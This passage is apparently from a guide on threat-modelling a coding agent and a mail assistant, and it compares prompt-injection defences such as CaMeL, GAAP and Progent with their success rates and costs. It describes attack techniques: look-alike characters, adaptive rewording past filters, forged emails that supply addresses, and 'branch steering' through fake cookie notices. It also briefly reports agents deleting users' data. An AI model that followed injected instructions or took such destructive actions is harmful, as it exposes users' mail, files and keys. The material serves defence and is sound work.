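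One candidate is the program that Mellafe Zuvic used to stop payments to an unapproved account. It refuses any tool that isn't in its policy, any value that isn't on the relevant list, any amount above a ceiling and any request that lacks protection against accidental repetition. It also refuses if it encounters an error. In tests it refused all 48 handmade attempts to get around it, including some that used invisible characters and look-alike letters. It also refused all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that had access to the reasons its earlier attempts had failed. The tests also exposed a bug in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers never treat as larger than a ceiling.

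For Agent B, the policy would be a list of people who may receive mail. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of such a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. The developer therefore has to add each new correspondent by hand, which is tolerable for a programmer but probably unworkable for a salesperson.

A recipient list doesn't control which document a permitted person gets. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAAP, a system that asks the user to approve each combination of data and recipient, such as one file and one email address. GAAP saves each answer, so it asks fewer questions as the user repeats tasks. It also logs disclosures. If the agent has given an airline the user's passport number, GAAP treats a later confirmation from the airline as possibly containing it and checks before the agent forwards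 the confirmation to a friend.

GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in its evaluation, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell by up to 10%. It would also cover a message the agent got wrong without an attacker's involvement, because it applies whatever the reason for the disclosure. But it protects only confidentiality, so an agent under GAAP could still delete the mailbox. Stanley and colleagues designed it for assistants with well-defined tools, and they note that coding agents, which write shell scripts as they go, are harder to analyse. GAAP therefore suits Agent B much better than Agent A.

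Deletion needs a different check. The system in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) attaches conditions to each action based on what the user is trying to do. If the user names a file to delete, the system checks the path. If the user asks for a general cleanup, it checks that a backup exists. The backup check might have saved several of the people who lost data to an agent. Developers write and review these policies in advance, with a model's help. When the researchers had a model repeatedly write policies for the same action, with randomness turned off, the versions had an average similarity of only 0.76, which is a good reason not to generate new ones for each task.

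### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Suppose the developer asks Agent B to send this week's report to their manager. CaMeL's first model plans the work without seeing any mail or files, and writes a program that finds the report, looks up the manager's address and sends the email. If the report contains an instruction to copy it to a stranger, Agent B doesn't do so, because the program has no step for that and the second model, which reads the mail and files, can't add one.

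An attacker could still change a value that the program uses. If the program takes the manager's address from a recent email, a forged email could supply the wrong one. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that every value carries a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter (the component that runs the program) checks the labels against a policy. The report's label lists the developer and the manager as readers, so the interpreter blocks any call that would send it to anyone else.

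This works only if the labels and policies are right. Somebody has to decide who may read each document, and carelessly choosing "everyone" would remove the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any such policies, because their results would otherwise have depended on which ones they chose. Their figures therefore measure only how well CaMeL stops text from adding new actions.

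In that test, each of five models faced 949 attacks, with the work divided among several agents. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded on average. When each agent used CaMeL separately, the rate was 0.2%, and every remaining success was a case of boundary laundering. The rate fell to zero when the agents also kept instructions and data apart during handovers.

CaMeL is less secure with agents that operate a screen. An email tool only sends email, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the first model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement can lead the agent down an existing branch and onto a malicious site. The paper calls this *branch steering*. It is another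 reason to keep both agents away from the developer's browser sessions.

### What the controls cost in usefulness

Researchers have measured the cost of several of these designs. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Design | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Industrial maintenance tasks, five models | Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average |
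| CaMeL for agents that use a screen | OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks | The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models |
| GAAP | Tasks for personal assistants | Task success fell by up to 10% |
| Gong and colleagues' policies | Command-line, app and phone tasks | Usefulness fell by 9.33% and delays rose by 6.83% |

Individual models differ widely from the average for CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points, Claude Fable 5 lost 21.4, and the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, lost 43.8. They see a trend towards smaller losses in more capable models. That is plausible, but Fable 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 without CaMeL and lost about four times as many points with it.

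Most of the failures occurred because the first model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When the result of one step showed that the task needed another step, the agent couldn't add it. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for Agent A's debugging but a reasonable fit for much of Agent B's work.

A comparison of ten defences in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. CaMeL was the most effective overall but had the largest cost on four of the five models. Cheaper defences sometimes failed against attacks that adapted to them. The PIGuard filter, for example, blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% through once an attacking model had a few attempts to reword them.

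How much a defence reduces task success also depends on how open-ended the work is. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call for a given request, lowered success rates by no more than 7 points on the simpler tasks. On more open-ended tasks, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE, which checks whether sensitive values came from the user, lowered it only to 43.3%, but some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed ROPE. A newer model than GPT-4o-mini might cope better with both defences.

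Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed less often when the user's request is specific. With no defence in place, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to find details such as the amount of a bill, and 87.5% when the user left the action itself to outside content. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but a high rate makes sense, because an agent told to do whatever a document asks can't tell an attacker's request from the rest of the document. The developer should therefore ask Agent B to "tell Dana that Tuesday works" rather than to "do what Dana's email says".

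### An assistant needs what isolation takes away

Isolation works well for untested code because the code usually doesn't need anything valuable. A developer who doesn't trust a script can run it in an empty virtual machine, look at the result and delete the machine. Agent A can run in much the same way, because a copy of the project is nearly all it needs.

Agent B sorts mail, so it can't do its job on a machine without any. It is useful because it reads messages that anybody can send and connects them with private files, and an attacker wants to use those same abilities. A separate machine can keep Agent B away from the source code and the keys, but it can't protect the mailbox, which the agent has to read. IMDA accepts that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, and asks that they do so deliberately instead of leaving the choice to default settings.

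The AI Now Institute would forgo the helpfulness of such agents. It recommends against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical environments, including the host machine, configuration files and online services. Agents A and B would both fail this test even after the redesign, because A reads web pages and runs code, while B reads strangers' mail and uses an online mail service. More approvals would not satisfy the institute either, because it has doubts about human oversight.

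The Frontier Model Forum would keep the agents but limit each permission to one task. To answer a question about a contract, Agent B would get access to that contract and that email thread, then lose it afterwards. This limits the damage from an attack or a mistake, but it doesn't prevent the attack, because the agent still has the permission when it reads the email that might be hostile.

Somebody also has to grant each permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 survey of permission systems, notes that granting permissions automatically reduces prompts but gives users less transparency and control.

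For recurring work, where granting permissions each time is awkward, the developer could attach them to the skill instead. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes that skills declare what they need, as phone apps do, so that a skill for summarising text could not send network requests without explicit authorisation. A calendar skill could have standing permission to read mail and add events, but not to invite people, because an invitation is also an outgoing message. The skill would then have no outward channel, and so no leak paths, and would never need to ask for permission.

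The institute's advice is right for the keys, the live website and anything else the developer could not accept losing, so the redesign removes access to them. Following the same advice for the mailbox would mean having no mail assistant, which is sensible for a lawyer or a journalist with confidential sources. A developer whose inbox is mostly meeting requests could reasonably accept the remaining risk, provided that Agent B gets only the documents it needs for each task. Neither the institute nor the Forum is a neutral judge of how much convenience is worth, because the institute opposes the use of agents in critical systems and the Forum's members sell agents.

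### Did we do a good job?

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, under *What is threat modeling?*, includes the question "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack sees the value of this wording for beginners but keeps his own, because he thinks "good enough" distracts from whether the work improves over time.

The developer can start by trying to break the new arrangement. IMDA recommends deliberately attempting forbidden actions, because a network rule that looks correct may have no effect if another setting overrides it. On the laptop, these tests would cover most of the redesign:

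- Agent A tries to open a private document and to contact a blocked address.
- Agent B tries to email somebody who isn't on the list.
- Each agent tries to delete the backups with every login available to it.
- Agent B gets a request to "clean up the folder" at the end of a long session, and should wait for approval before it deletes anything.

In the first three tests, the operating system, the proxy or the online service should block the action. If the model itself refuses, the control hasn't been tested, and the developer needs to repeat the test with a command typed by hand.

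A web page could still lead Agent A to leak some source code or push a hidden flaw, and Agent B could still draft a misleading reply that the developer approves. The developer can accept these risks on their own behalf, but their employer owns the source code, so the employer has to agree to the risks to the code.

### When to revise it

A new tool is the clearest reason to revise the threat model. Suppose the developer lets Agent B search the web to look up the people who write to it. The agent would then have three untrusted sources and one ungated channel, which adds 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ungated paths to the existing four. Web search would therefore more than double the number of ways to steal data without approval, even though it looks harmless.

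A new model is another reason, even if the permissions stay the same. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The rate for the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was only 2.1%, perhaps because it often failed to complete any task, harmful or not. A more capable replacement may therefore be easier to manipulate, so the developer should rerun the tests before giving it access to the mailbox. A new model can also make a stricter design worthwhile, since the cost of CaMeL varies so much between models.

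After an incident, the developer should replace the affected credentials before working out what happened. IMDA recommends doing so at once if an agent behaves strangely, if somebody discloses a security flaw or if a skill turns out to be malicious. It also recommends restoring the agent's machine from a clean copy, but warns that this may not be enough if the agent had access to long-term memory or online services. For example, restoring Agent B's machine would not recall a sent email or remove a forwarding rule from the mail account. The developer then needs to find out which assumption failed and correct it in the threat model. The developer can also use other people's incidents, such as the one at PocketOS, to correct the model without suffering the same harm.
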